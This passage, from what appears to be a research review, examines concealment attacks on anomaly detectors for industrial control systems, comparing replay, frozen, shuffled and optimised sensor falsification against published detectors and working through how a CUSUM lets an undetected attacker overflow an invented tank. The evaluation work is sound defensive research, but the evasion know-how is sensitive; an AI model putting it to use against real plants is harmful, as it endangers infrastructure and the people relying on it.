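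An attacker who alters an image starts from a picture that the network recognises correctly and tries to change it very little. A concealment attack instead starts from data that show a physical anomaly, and the attacker has to remove the signs of it. The further a tank has overfilled, the further its reported level usually has to move. A large alteration may therefore reflect a large anomaly rather than a robust detector.

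### Measuring the same change in different ways

The right measure of how much the data were changed depends on the question. The number of altered signals shows how much of the plant an attacker must control, and the number of altered time steps shows for how long. The distance between the original and altered readings, after scaling, shows how close the original data are to the point where the alarm would stop. Dividing each change by the sensor's noise shows whether it could pass for measurement error. The mismatch between physically related signals, such as a tank's level and its flows, shows whether an independent check could catch the alteration.

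These measures can rank two alterations in opposite orders. Suppose a plant has a level meter and forty other sensors, including inflow and outflow meters, all read once per second. Noise has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres on the level meter and 2 per cent of the range on each of the other sensors. A full-range inflow or outflow would change the level by 0.5 millimetres per second. An attacker who falsifies data for ten minutes could either lower the reported level by 300 millimetres and alter nothing else, or leave the reported level unchanged and move each of the other forty readings by 2 per cent of its range.

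| Measure | Level meter only, 300 mm | Forty sensors, 2% each | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals altered | 1 | 40 | Level meter |
| Readings altered | 600 | 24,000 | Level meter |
| Largest change, level range 1,000 mm | 0.30 | 0.02 | Forty sensors |
| Euclidean distance, level range 1,000 mm | 0.30 | 0.13 | Forty sensors |
| Euclidean distance, level range 5,000 mm | 0.06 | 0.13 | Level meter |
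| Euclidean distance in units of noise | 150 | 6.3 | Forty sensors |
| Mismatch between level and flows | 300 mm | At most 12 mm | Forty sensors |

The Euclidean distance (L2 norm) for the forty small changes is √(40 × 0.02²), or about 0.13. The distance for the level meter depends on the range used to scale it. It is 0.30 if researchers divide by the 1,000 millimetres over which the level varied in the recording, and 0.06 if they divide by the full 5,000 millimetres that the meter can measure. Both choices are reasonable, but the level meter's change is larger than the forty small changes under the first and smaller under the second.

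Each of the forty changes is one standard deviation of noise, so a monitor that checks sensors one at a time would rarely detect it. A monitor that combined all forty shifts in the right directions would measure a shift of 6.3 standard deviations. An attacker who controls only the level meter can't make the combined change, although it is smaller by four of the seven measures.

### Limiting the number of altered sensors

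Zizzo and colleagues limited how many signals their attacker could alter, but not how much it could alter each one. They attacked an LSTM predictor for SWaT that kept running sums of each signal's residuals. One version monitored 12 sensors and the other 26 sensors and actuators. An attack counted as hidden only if no alarm sounded during the episode, a stricter test than the reduction in recall that Erba and colleagues measured in 2020.

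| | 12 sensors | 26 sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected without concealment, of 34 | 24 | 29 |
| Of these, hidden by the attacker | 23 | 27 |
| Altered signals per hidden attack, average | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Altered signals per hidden attack, median | 2 | 2 |
| Altered signals per hidden attack, maximum | 10 | 16 |
| Attacks hidden by altering one signal | 10 | 10 |

The averages are higher than the medians because a few attacks disturbed much of the plant. With 12 monitored sensors, the attacker could hide 17 of the 23 attacks by altering one or two sensors, but three attacks required altering eight to ten. Attacks that had set off alarms on at least six sensors required 5.63 altered sensors on average, and the others required 1.4. The number of sensors the attacker must alter therefore depends heavily on the physical anomaly, and an average such as 2.87 reflects this set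 of attacks as much as the detector.

Hiding an attack by altering few sensors took a lot of knowledge. The attacker knew the network, its thresholds and how the process would develop, but not the random noise on each sensor. That noise caused all three failures, one with 12 signals and two with 26. The altered data passed the attacker's test, but noise in the data the detector received pushed the residuals over the threshold. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector in the same way and fed it the same altered data, 18 of the 23 attacks with 12 signals stayed hidden, as did 15 of the 27 with 26 signals.

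Replay needs no knowledge of the detector, but it had to alter an average of 10.26 of the 26 signals and failed on six attacks. Knowledge of the detector can therefore partly make up for limited access to signals, and the number of altered signals doesn't show how much knowledge the attacker needed.

### Simple patterns against published detectors

An attacker can also make no attempt to keep the changes small. *No Need to Know Physics* tested four published detectors with patterns that an attacker could prepare in advance from normal recordings. The patterns were a constant reading at each sensor's average, random noise with the sensor's usual average and spread, and replay. A revised 2022 study, included in Erba's dissertation, covers six detectors and adds a frozen reading, which repeats the last value from before the attack, and a replay with its time steps in random order.

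Erba designed the later patterns to break one property of the data at a time. Partial replay breaks spatial consistency, the fit between readings taken at the same moment. Shuffled replay breaks temporal consistency, the plausible order of readings over time. A frozen reading breaks statistical consistency, the signal's usual average and spread. If a detector misses one of these patterns, it has probably not learned the corresponding property.

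The table gives recall when the attacker altered every signal the detector used. A dash marks a combination that neither study reported.

| Detector and data | No concealment | Replay | Constant average | Random noise | Frozen value | Shuffled replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD, SWaT | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | – | – |
| PASAD, BATADAL | 0.24 | – | – | – | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Autoregressive model, BATADAL | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.29 |
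| SFIG, BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.15 |
| SVM, simulated SWaT | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Autoencoder, BATADAL | 0.63 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM autoencoder, BATADAL | 0.63 | – | – | – | 0.003 | 0.37 |
| CNN autoencoder, BATADAL | 0.70 | – | – | – | 0.003 | 0.004 |

PASAD compares a single sensor's recent readings with a cluster of typical sequences and raises an alarm when they are too far from the cluster's centre. On SWaT, the constant average and random noise each reduced recall to 0.06, slightly below the false-positive rate of 0.07, so the detector no longer distinguished anomalous steps from normal ones. It had learned which values are typical but not the order in which they occur. On BATADAL, freezing the reading raised recall from 0.24 to 0.47. A constant average lies near the cluster's centre, whereas a frozen reading can lie anywhere, so the position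 of the altered data matters more here than the size of the change.

The autoregressive model predicts one sensor's next value from its recent values and accumulates the errors in a CUSUM. A flat signal produced no alarms because it is easy to predict. Random noise with the sensor's usual spread was unpredictable, and the detector flagged slightly more steps than before, but when the spread of the noise was a fifth smaller, recall fell to 0.05. Whether the detector appeared to check temporal consistency therefore depended on the pattern. *No Need to Know Physics* concluded that it does not, while the 2022 study concluded from shuffled replay that it does.

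SFIG learns rules from normal data, such as which ranges of sensor values occur together with which pump states. When every signal is flat, the reported data contain no events that could break a rule. Random noise initially failed to hide attacks because it produced actuator states that broke rules. When the actuators reported constant or nonexistent states, recall dropped to 0.05, because no rule covered a state that had never occurred in training. A basic check for valid actuator states would catch the nonexistent ones. SFIG also missed partial replay, although the autoencoders caught it. Its recall was 0.36 when three of 43 signals were replayed and 0.01 when four were.

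The support vector machine (SVM) was the only detector to withstand both the constant and the random pattern. It draws a boundary between normal and anomalous data, using pairs of readings from three simulated sensors, taken 100 time steps apart. Unlike most of the detectors, it learned from examples of both kinds. Only replaying all three sensors hid the anomalies; replaying two left a recall of 0.77. When trained on normal data alone, the SVM still resisted the constant and random patterns, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.04 to 0.14. When the researchers removed either the comparison between sensors or the comparison over time, at least one constant pattern reduced recall to zero.

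The tests with constant readings are weak evidence of resilience, though. A constant pattern gives this SVM essentially the same input at every step, so it flags all of the steps or none, depending on which side of the boundary that single point lies on. In the version without a comparison over time, a constant average left recall at 1.00 and a constant median reduced it to 0. The random pattern is better evidence because it covers many different points.

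All three autoencoders missed frozen readings. The plain autoencoder processed one time step at a time, so it could not check the order of the readings. The LSTM and CNN versions processed two steps, but only the LSTM kept a substantial part of its recall under shuffled replay. Erba counts the LSTM and SFIG as detecting shuffled replay, although it hid 42 per cent of the LSTM's correct detections and 68 per cent of SFIG's.

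Erba then combined a linear model of the process with a check for unusually low variation. On BATADAL, frozen readings and shuffled replay each raised this detector's recall from 0.61 without concealment to 1.00, at a false-positive rate of 0.01. The test excluded white-box attackers.

*No Need to Know Physics* describes its patterns as easy for a human operator to spot. With images, by contrast, people miss the alteration and still recognise the picture correctly. A limit based on human perception would have excluded attacks that defeated three of the four detectors.

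### Optimised changes to five detectors

Simple patterns show that large changes can evade detection, but not how small a change is enough. In *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2023) used full knowledge of the detector to look for smaller changes. They report complete evasion of a wide range of detectors with fewer altered samples than the earlier patterns needed. Erba's dissertation gives the detailed results for five detectors, all on SWaT. One is a linear time-invariant (LTI) model that predicts three tank levels from 22 other signals.

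The table compares replay with the version of the optimised attack that alters only anomalous steps the detector had flagged and ends once the alarm stops. In each pair, the figure for replay comes first. The numbers of signals and the distances are averages per altered step.

| Detector | Recall, no concealment | Recall | Signals altered | Euclidean distance | Steps altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
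| Autoregressive model | 0.29 | 0.09 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 13.6 / 2.1 | 541 / 74 |
| PASAD | 0.64 | 0.10 / 0.006 | 1 / 1 | 13.7 / 8.3 | 53,859 / 24,842 |
| LTI model | 0.69 | 0.004 / 0.046 | 21.4 / 2.9 | 69.6 / 59.4 | 53,863 / 37,385 |
| SVM | 0.63 | 0 / 0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 87.1 / 7.5 | 53,897 / 34,187 |
| SFIG | 0.68 | 0.000 / 0.002 | 28.4 / 2.8 | 69.6 / 0.14 | 53,863 / 36,704 |

Evasion was nearly complete on all five detectors, but the two that monitor a single sensor were the only ones on which the optimised attack lowered recall clearly more than replay did. Replay concealed more than the optimised attack on the LTI model, where the dissertation's text rounds the remaining recall of 0.046 to zero. The two attacks were nearly equal on the SVM and SFIG.

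The SVM's resilience in the 2020 test was specific to one detector on simulated data and does not extend to SVMs in general. The 2023 version learned from real SWaT data from normal operation and compared readings one second apart. Frozen readings and shuffled replay each reduced its recall to zero.

The optimised attack altered fewer samples partly because it left alone the anomalous steps that the detector had not flagged. SWaT has about 53,900 anomalous steps, and the LTI model flagged 69.4 per cent of them, or about 37,400. The attack altered 37,385. The same calculation gives almost exactly the published numbers for the SVM and SFIG, so on these three detectors the reduction did not come from making each alteration more effective. A replay attacker who could see the alarms could also skip the unflagged steps, although switching between true and replayed readings might cause new alarms.

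For PASAD and the autoregressive model, concealment took fewer altered steps than the detector had flagged. PASAD had flagged about 34,500 steps, but altering 24,842 was enough. Both detectors use earlier readings, so one altered value can also prevent alarms at later steps. The autoregressive model's counts are much lower, probably because it ran on about one reading in a hundred, so its 74 altered steps aren't comparable with the other numbers.

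The results for the LTI model depend heavily on the choice of measure. Optimisation reduced the number of altered signals from 21.4 to 2.9, a large difference for an attacker who has to gain access to each one, but the Euclidean distance fell only from 69.6 to 59.4. In another version of the attack, which minimised the residual at every anomalous step, the distance was 67.3, above the 66.1 for frozen readings. This is probably because the distances use unscaled readings, so tank levels in millimetres outweigh everything else. Replay had the same average distance on the LTI model and on SFIG, although it altered seven more signals on SFIG.

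The distances for SFIG have a more serious problem, because they may be on different scales. Erba compares 0.136 for the optimised attack with 66.05 for frozen readings and concludes that the optimised data are two orders of magnitude closer to the original. The dissertation doesn't give units. If every reading were scaled from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance across 51 signals would be √51, or about 7.1, so 66.05 must be on a different scale. In the earlier study, SFIG used readings scaled from 0 to 1. If 0.136 is on that scale, it would equal 136 millimetres on a level meter with a range of 1,000 millimetres, which is about twice 66. The reduction from 28.4 altered signals to 2.8 is the safer result because it doesn't depend on scale.

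### Does a small change matter?

A small distance is useful evidence that a model is fragile. If slightly changing a few readings can stop an alarm, a badly calibrated sensor might stop it too, without any attacker. Erba also gives a methodological reason for measuring the smallest sufficient change, which is that the simple patterns were not optimised, so nobody could tell how much of the change they made was unnecessary without comparing them with a stronger attack. However, a search can only show that a change of a certain size is sufficient, and if it finds none, a better search still might.

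The opposite view is that only access and physical consistency limit a real attacker. Erba measures an attacker's effort by the number of signals, because the hard part is gaining control of a communication channel. The attacker can then report any value. Zizzo and colleagues also limit the number of compromised sensors, although they point out that the changes in the 2020 water-network study could be extremely large.

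The evidence favours measuring security mainly by what an attacker can access. Constant readings defeated several detectors although the changes were not small, and replay often did as well as optimisation. Zizzo and colleagues also describe a study by Kravchik and Shabtai in which the attacker could not send separate data to the detector and the controllers, so the same altered data had to deceive the detector and still carry out the physical attack. Because of this constraint, rather than a limit on the size of the changes, Kravchik and Shabtai found no effective attack, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states.

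Distance remains useful for comparing detectors when the attacker has the same access to each and the readings have the same scale. The percentage limits in the 2021 SWaT and WADI study can be used for this comparison, but they don't describe what an intruder could do.

### Physical and statistical measures since 2025

In physical systems, a larger change can even be less effective. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* contrasts electricity grids with image classification, where stronger noise quickly raises the attack's success rate but only slightly lowers a standard measure of visual similarity. On a grid, the same noise may fail because the measurements must pass a physical check.

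Some newer studies therefore measure physical consistency directly. Nishad and colleagues count an alteration as a success only if it breaks no constraint, then look for the smallest Euclidean change that succeeds. An attacker therefore can't make up for an impossible reading by keeping the others close to the original. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) also notes that process constraints make the possible attacks substantially different from conventional adversarial examples. However, a constraint that tests a weak relation rules out few alterations.

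Requiring each reading to stay within its operating range is a particularly weak constraint. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) uses it to test models that predict conditions in a nuclear reactor's cooling system, rather than detectors. The attacker altered 1, 3, 5 or 10 of 102 inputs and kept each within its physical range. A simple range check could not distinguish such values from normal ones, but the study's claim that no detector monitoring channels individually could do so is too broad. The autoregressive model monitored only one sensor and still flagged random noise with a normal average and spread, because the sequence of values was implausible.

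According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, recent attack methods use physical relations between channels to keep falsified data coherent, but nobody measures how much a conservation law reduces the attacker's options. Such a measure would describe the whole set of alterations still available to an attacker, rather than the size of a single alteration. The study takes a step towards this by comparing how much pedestrian traffic an attacker could misplace with and without the conservation check.

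Another approach is to measure how much the anomaly score changes, regardless of how far the altered data are from the original. Suppose the score is the squared distance from the normal average, in units of each sensor's noise. A reading that is 3 units too high on one sensor and 4 on another scores 9 + 16 = 25. If both deviations change sign, the score is still 25, although the altered reading is 10 units from the original. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) finds that the transformations that leave its score unchanged are weighted versions of rotations and reflections, with the same transformation applied at every time step.

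That study concerns the data engineers use to design a controller, not the data a finished detector receives, but it shows another way a ranking can reverse. It compares the effects of the score-preserving attack and a gradient-based one on the controlled system's stability. The gradient-based attack did more harm when the changes to the data were small, and the score-preserving attack did more when they were large, so a comparison at a single perturbation size would have shown only one of these results.

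Some attacks change no values. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack on industrial network monitoring that changes when observations arrive but not what they contain. Any distance computed on the values alone would be zero, however late the observations arrived.

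## Whether an undetected attack can still do harm: measuring stealth against physical impact

Changing readings until a detector stops raising alarms can also undo the attack. Suppose an attacker reports a tank level 300 millimetres too low, so that the controller keeps the inlet valve open and the tank overflows. The detector raises an alarm because the reported level doesn't fit the inflow. The attacker then moves the reported level closer to the true one until the alarm stops. Recall drops to zero, but the controller also receives the more accurate level and closes the valve before the tank overflows.

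In a test on recorded data, this would count as a complete success. The recorded water level can't respond to the altered readings, so the time steps keep their anomalous labels and every step without an alarm counts as a miss. To find out whether the disguised attack still does harm, researchers have to pass the altered readings to the controller, in a plant or a simulation, and measure how the physical process responds.

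Attackers don't always have to trade stealth against physical impact. In the 2020 study by Erba and colleagues, the controllers kept working with true readings, so hiding the attack from the detector didn't reduce its impact. In that setting, the detector's recall is a reasonable measure of the attack's success. When the controller and the detector read the same data, the attacker does face this trade-off, and evaluators have to report both stealth and impact.

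### Harm per minute against time between false alarms

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed a way to measure the trade-off between stealth and physical impact. Their attacker controls a sensor or an actuator, knows the detector's model, statistical test and threshold, and chooses the most harmful attack that never raises an alarm. The attacker is also adaptive, so if the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker switches to a weaker attack that stays below the new one.

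If an attacker adapts every attack to stay below the detection threshold, recall is zero at every threshold and can't be used to tell a good detector from a bad one. The ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, has the same problem. Researchers usually compute it by running the same attacks at every threshold, so a lower threshold seems to catch attacks that an adaptive attacker would already have replaced.

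Urbina and colleagues therefore plot two other quantities. The vertical axis shows the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause, such as millimetres of water level per minute. The horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms, which they estimate by dividing the length of an attack-free run by the number of alarms in it. They prefer this to a false-positive rate because operators can easily judge a figure such as one false alarm per hour, and because some detectors use a varying number of readings for each decision. Each threshold gives one point on a curve. If one detector's curve lies below another's, undetected attacks can do less harm under the first detector for the same number of false alarms.

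An example from the SWaT testbed shows why a measure other than the ROC curve is useful. One detector used a simple linear model of the stage that controls the water's acidity and tracked a running sum of the residuals. It caught every attack in a first round of tests, so its ROC curve would have been perfect. But against an adaptive attacker, a larger linear model could not keep the water from becoming acidic enough to damage the plant.

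### How far a CUSUM lets an attacker go

The undetected deviation for a CUSUM follows directly from its definition. Urbina and colleagues keep a single sum *S* of the absolute values of the residuals *r*, with an allowance δ and an alarm limit τ:

$$S_{k+1}=\max(0,\;S_k+|r_k|-\delta)$$

Because the maximum can only raise the sum, after *N* steps *S* is at least as large as the total of all residuals minus *N*δ. An attacker who starts from *S* = 0 and wants to keep *S* at or below τ must therefore satisfy

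$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}|r_k|\;\le\;\tau+N\delta$$

The attacker can use up τ once and then add δ at every step. Over a long attack, the average deviation per step approaches δ, so τ hardly matters. A detector that checks each reading separately against a threshold τ₀ permits a total deviation of *N*τ₀ over *N* steps, because the attacker can use the whole threshold again at every step.

Whether these residuals add up to a physical deviation depends on how the model makes its predictions. If it predicts the next tank level from the last reported level and the flows, each residual widens the gap between the reported and the true level, and the gap can reach τ + *N*δ. If it calculates the level from the flows alone, starting from a known level, the residual equals the whole gap, and the same inequality limits the average gap to about δ in a long attack. But small flow meter errors would then accumulate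 and cause false alarms, so engineers usually correct such a model with the reported readings.

### An invented tank

Suppose the level in a tank rises by 0.5 millimetres per second while the inlet valve is open. The controller closes the valve when the reported level is 400 millimetres above the low mark, and the tank overflows 250 millimetres higher. The detector takes one reading per second and predicts the next level from the last reported one. An attacker starts to under-report the level at the low mark. The valve closes after *N* seconds, when

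$$0.5N-(\tau+\delta N)=400, \quad\text{so}\quad N=\frac{400+\tau}{0.5-\delta}$$

With an allowance of 0.2 millimetres and a limit of 2, this takes 1,340 seconds. By then the true level has risen by 670 millimetres, 270 more than the reported level, and the tank has overflowed without an alarm.

How much more often a stricter setting causes false alarms depends on the noise. In the table, residuals during normal operation are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 millimetres. The times between false alarms are approximate.

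| Residuals added up | Allowance (mm) | Limit (mm) | Time between false alarms | Hidden gap (mm) | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.24 | 2.00 | 18 months | 373 | Yes |
| Absolute | 0.20 | 2.00 | 30 hours | 270 | Yes |
| Absolute | 0.20 | 1.00 | 17 minutes | 268 | Yes |
| Absolute | 0.18 | 2.00 | 70 minutes | 228 | No |
| Signed | 0.05 | 3.85 | 30 hours | 49 | No |

Halving the limit makes false alarms about a hundred times as frequent and reduces the hidden gap by only 2 millimetres. Lowering the allowance by a tenth prevents the overflow but makes false alarms about 25 times as frequent. The allowance can't go much lower, because the average absolute residual without an attack is 0.16 millimetres, and an allowance below that would make the sum climb steadily on normal data.

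The last row is for a CUSUM with separate sums for positive and negative residuals, like the one Jia and colleagues attacked in 2021. Normal noise partly cancels in these sums, so the allowance can be much smaller. At the same false-alarm rate, the hidden gap shrinks to less than a fifth. The advantage would probably be smaller in a real plant, because a model that is always slightly off in the same direction produces residuals that don't cancel.

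A detector that checks each reading separately would need a threshold of about 0.9 millimetres to raise only one false alarm in 30 hours. The true level rises by 0.5 millimetres per second, so the attacker could report an unchanging level undetected until the tank overflowed.

Even the settings that prevent the overflow do so for only one filling, because the attacker could keep widening the gap while the tank drains and refills. As long as the allowance is above zero, a CUSUM of this kind limits how fast the gap grows but not how large it can become. The slower growth gives the operator time to check the level against an independent gauge.

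### Results from a testbed, a water utility and a simulated grid

Urbina and colleagues applied their measure in three settings because no single setting is well suited to measuring both false alarms and physical harm. Recordings from a working plant give realistic false alarms, but nobody can attack the plant to measure the harm. A simulation allows any attack but gives less credible false alarms. A testbed falls between the two because it can be attacked, but some attacks would damage its equipment.

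On the acidity stage of SWaT, they ran ten undetected attacks of about four minutes each against three models. The attacker needed more than five minutes to reach a damaging acidity against the largest nonlinear model, and less than three against a linear one. Two comparisons give different results for a smaller nonlinear model. In one, it kept the water out of the damaging range for the whole attack, and in the other, for less than three minutes, perhaps because the thresholds differed. No model could prevent the damage indefinitely. The graph for this stage covers only settings that produce a false alarm every half minute to two minutes, which no operator would tolerate, so the ranking of the models may not hold at usable settings.

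The tank experiment on the same testbed covers more realistic settings. It used 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes. When the detector checked single readings, the tank overflowed unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. A CUSUM detector prevented any spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate is based on about three false alarms in an eight-hour run without attacks, so the true average interval could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 hours.

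It is also unclear whether the CUSUM result is a worst case. If the published allowance is in metres and applies to every one-second step, the inequality above would permit a gap of several metres within 40 minutes, far more than an overflow requires. In that case, either the detector compared the readings with something steadier than the last reported level, or the 20 attacks were weaker than the strongest possible one. The units are also unclear, because the deviation is in metres per second in the graph but in metres in the text.

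For the second setting, Urbina and colleagues recorded the network traffic of a large water utility in the United States with more than a hundred controllers. They calculated how far a false reading could depart from the recorded one in ten minutes without raising an alarm. The CUSUM again allowed smaller deviations than a check of single readings. A model that predicted a signal from its own past and from a closely correlated signal allowed smaller deviations than one that used only the signal's own past, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two signals. They could measure deviations only in the reported values, because they couldn't tell from the recording how the water would have responded.

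The third setting was a simulated electricity grid in which the attacker manipulated an actuator to push the frequency away from its normal value. Models that included the control commands reduced the undetected deviation roughly tenfold compared with models that only extrapolated the frequency. The deviation persisted when the controller responded only to the current error, but the frequency returned to normal when the controller also responded to the accumulated error. The temporary deviation could still be large, and even a short one can damage generators. A study that reports only the state at the end of an attack would miss the temporary deviation. When the attacker falsified sensor readings instead, the choice of controller made no difference in the long run, because the controller was correcting the wrong value.

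Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that the measure fails when an attacker controls all sensors and actuators. Such an attacker can report exactly the readings the model predicts while steering the process to any state. The residual then stays at zero, so no threshold detects the attack. A curve of harm against false alarms is therefore valid only for a stated set of signals under the attacker's control.

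### A white-box test in which evasion removed the effect

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, studied an attacker whose false readings reach both the controller and the detector. They argue that this is more realistic than sending separate data to each, since an attacker in the field may be able to tamper with a sensor but not with the plant's internal network. They conclude that even an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector had to give up the intended physical effect to evade it.

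They built detectors from small convolutional networks, autoencoders and principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that compresses the signals into a few combinations and reconstructs the signals from those. A detector raises an alarm when the largest scaled residual stays above a threshold for a set time. To test evasion, they selected 18 SWaT attacks that used falsified sensor readings and searched for changes to the readings that would bring the residual below the threshold.

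In the main example, a false high level reading causes the controller to drain a tank too far. When the detector monitored only that level sensor, the search found altered readings that raised no alarm and stayed high throughout the attack, so the tank should still have run low. When Kravchik and Shabtai added a second signal to the model, the search again avoided an alarm, but the readings had moved back to what the detector predicted for normal operation and would no longer have drained the tank. Autoencoders gave the same result. For some other attacks, the search failed to preserve the physical effect even with a single signal.

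The difference between one signal and two makes physical sense. A constant high level is easy to predict from its own past, so a detector that sees only that signal has little basis for flagging it. If the detector also sees a related signal, such as a flow, it can check whether the two are consistent. Zizzo and colleagues later summarised the study as having found no effective attack, which omits the success against the one-signal model.

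The conclusion is broader than the test supports, mainly because the published algorithm reduces the residual until it falls below the threshold, without rewarding readings that preserve the physical effect. Moving the readings back to normal is an easy way to reduce the residual, so the search will tend to end there, even if other readings would both evade the detector and drain the tank. The search did account for the fact that each reading enters several overlapping predictions, but the paper doesn't report how many steps the search could take or whether it started from more than one point.

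The choice of attacks also favours the detector. All 18 came from the SWaT recording, and most SWaT attacks were not designed to be stealthy. Several abruptly set a reading to a false value. An adaptive attacker of the kind Urbina and colleagues describe would instead choose a slower deviation. The test therefore shows that this search could not disguise certain large anomalies, but not how large an anomaly could go undetected.

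Other parts of the evidence are thin. Kravchik and Shabtai illustrate individual attacks but don't report how many of the 18 kept their effect under each model. They report evasion results for the neural networks but none for PCA, although a version of PCA had the highest F1 in their SWaT comparison, 0.879. They had no access to the testbed, so they judged the physical effect from the altered readings. They also report that the search failed in every experiment when it could change the scaled readings by at most 0.05, but an attacker who controls a sensor wouldn't have to stay within that limit.

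Adding random noise to the detector's input made evasion even harder, because the noise during the attack differed from the noise during the search. A search that tested each change against many noise samples might have overcome this.

Kravchik and Shabtai state two of these limits themselves, that other attacks might be easier to disguise and that the real plant might respond differently from the model. A later summary by their group, CONCORDIA's *Anomaly detection for industrial control systems (ICS)*, repeats the conclusion without either limit, saying that the attacker "must abandon his/her goal of physically impacting the system".

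### False measurements that met a target

Two years earlier, Feng, Li and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Deep Learning-based Framework for Conducting Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*. They report that an attacker with little knowledge of a plant could produce false sensor readings that met a set goal and still got past the detector. They studied two systems, a laboratory gas pipeline and a water treatment system.

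For the pipeline, the attacker aimed to report a pressure lower than the true one by a fixed amount, either a tenth or a fifth of the normal range. A controller acting on such readings might let the pressure rise too far. The detector was an LSTM predictor that tested both individual residuals and their cumulative sum (CUSUM). The attacker did not know the detector but could observe and falsify the pressure readings, and in half of the scenarios could also observe the control commands.

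In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's goal concerned the reported pressure, and the data came from a recording, so no controller responded to the false readings. The experiment therefore shows how far the readings could differ from the true ones, but not that the pipeline would have reached a dangerous pressure. Feng and colleagues also allowed the readings to miss the goal at some time steps and gave evasion priority over reaching the goal when the two conflicted. An evasion rate from such a test is meaningful only alongside the deviation the attacker achieved.

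The claim that the attacker needs little prior knowledge also needs some qualification. Feng and colleagues describe learning from live observation, but because their recording was small, their software went through about 31 hours of it 50 times. Observing that much data live would take about two months.

### What could reconcile the two findings

Feng and colleagues count an attack as successful if a reading is wrong by a chosen amount, while Kravchik and Shabtai ask whether the readings would still produce a particular physical outcome. A pressure reading that is a tenth too low may meet the first definition but do no harm if the plant has a wide safety margin. In the invented tank, a hidden gap of 228 millimetres would meet only the first definition.

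Another difference is the number of signals that can reveal a falsified reading. The pipeline had one pressure sensor, and the remaining signals were commands and controller settings. This resembles the one-signal model that Kravchik and Shabtai's own search defeated. But the number of signals can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also report success on a water treatment system.

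The objective of the search probably matters most. Feng and colleagues included the attacker's goal in the objective, while Kravchik and Shabtai searched only for a low residual. *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) supports this explanation in a related setting, where controllers estimate the plant's state with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a model with noisy measurements. The attacker sought both a large error in the estimated state and a small residual. The resulting attacks caused large errors without detection, although the attacker did not know the plant's dynamics. The detector was not learned, so the result only shows that including impact in the objective can change the outcome.

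Another result conflicts more directly with Kravchik and Shabtai's conclusion. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) studies detectors that predict each sensor's reading from the others, so several models constrain any false reading. Kravchik and Shabtai themselves summarise the result: the attacker brought a reactor to a dangerous pressure with readings that both a linear model and a neural network accepted as normal. The study also treats the choice of thresholds as a game in which the defender sets a threshold for each sensor, weighing false alarms against the harm from the best undetected attack, and the attacker then responds. Thresholds chosen this way significantly reduced the harm without noticeably more false alarms.

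Relations between signals restrict an attacker, as Kravchik and Shabtai found, but they don't necessarily rule out every harmful deviation. The harm still possible depends on the plant, the signals the attacker controls and the detection thresholds. Neither study ran an experiment that could settle the disagreement for one plant. Such an experiment could give the attacker both aims, feed the altered readings to a simulated controller, and plot the harm against the time between false alarms.

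### Attack strength and adaptive attackers in recent work

Some newer studies report detection at several attack strengths, which is a step towards such a curve. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) compares attack methods against an LSTM detector at four settings, from 10 to 100 per cent. One method, which repeats small gradient steps, evaded the detector in 91 per cent of cases at the lowest setting, 76 and 38 per cent at the next two, and 58 per cent at the highest. Another method's evasion rate fell from 69 to 8 per cent. These results are roughly what one would expect if the settings measure how much of the data the attacker changes, because larger changes are easier to detect.

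The evasion rate in these results is one minus recall, as the published precision and F1 confirm. It doesn't show whether the cases that escaped detection were the harmful ones. An attack that evades detection 91 per cent of the time at a strength that barely affects the grid may be less dangerous than one that evades detection 8 per cent of the time at a strength that causes a blackout. The rates alone also don't show whether the attacker redesigned the attack for each detector.

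*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* studies a hydraulic rig and counts an attack as successful only if it causes harm without raising an alarm. Harm means that a second model, which diagnoses the condition of the rig's components, reports a degraded part as healthier than it is. Attacks designed only to cause harm produced the most errors but raised an alarm in at least 94.8 per cent of cases. Attacks designed only for stealth raised far fewer alarms but caused new errors in only 5.1 to 7.3 per cent of cases. Attacks designed for both caused errors in 11.9 to 16.9 per cent.

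These last attacks did better than purely stealthy ones on the combined count of undetected errors in four of five data splits. The advantage appeared mostly with small attacks. With larger attacks, both kinds raised more alarms and the difference disappeared. A researcher who tested only a single large size would have concluded that knowing the target does not help the attacker.

This study tests attackers who have full knowledge of the detector and adapt to it. The researchers designed new attacks for two learned detectors, GDN and the transformer network TranAD, and tested 128 combinations of altered channels and diagnostic tasks. Attacks that aimed for both stealth and harm exposed 24 to 34 combinations as vulnerable with GDN and 24 to 39 with TranAD, depending on how the data were divided. Purely stealthy attacks exposed 12 with GDN and 19 with TranAD on the one division for which the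 study gives a comparison.

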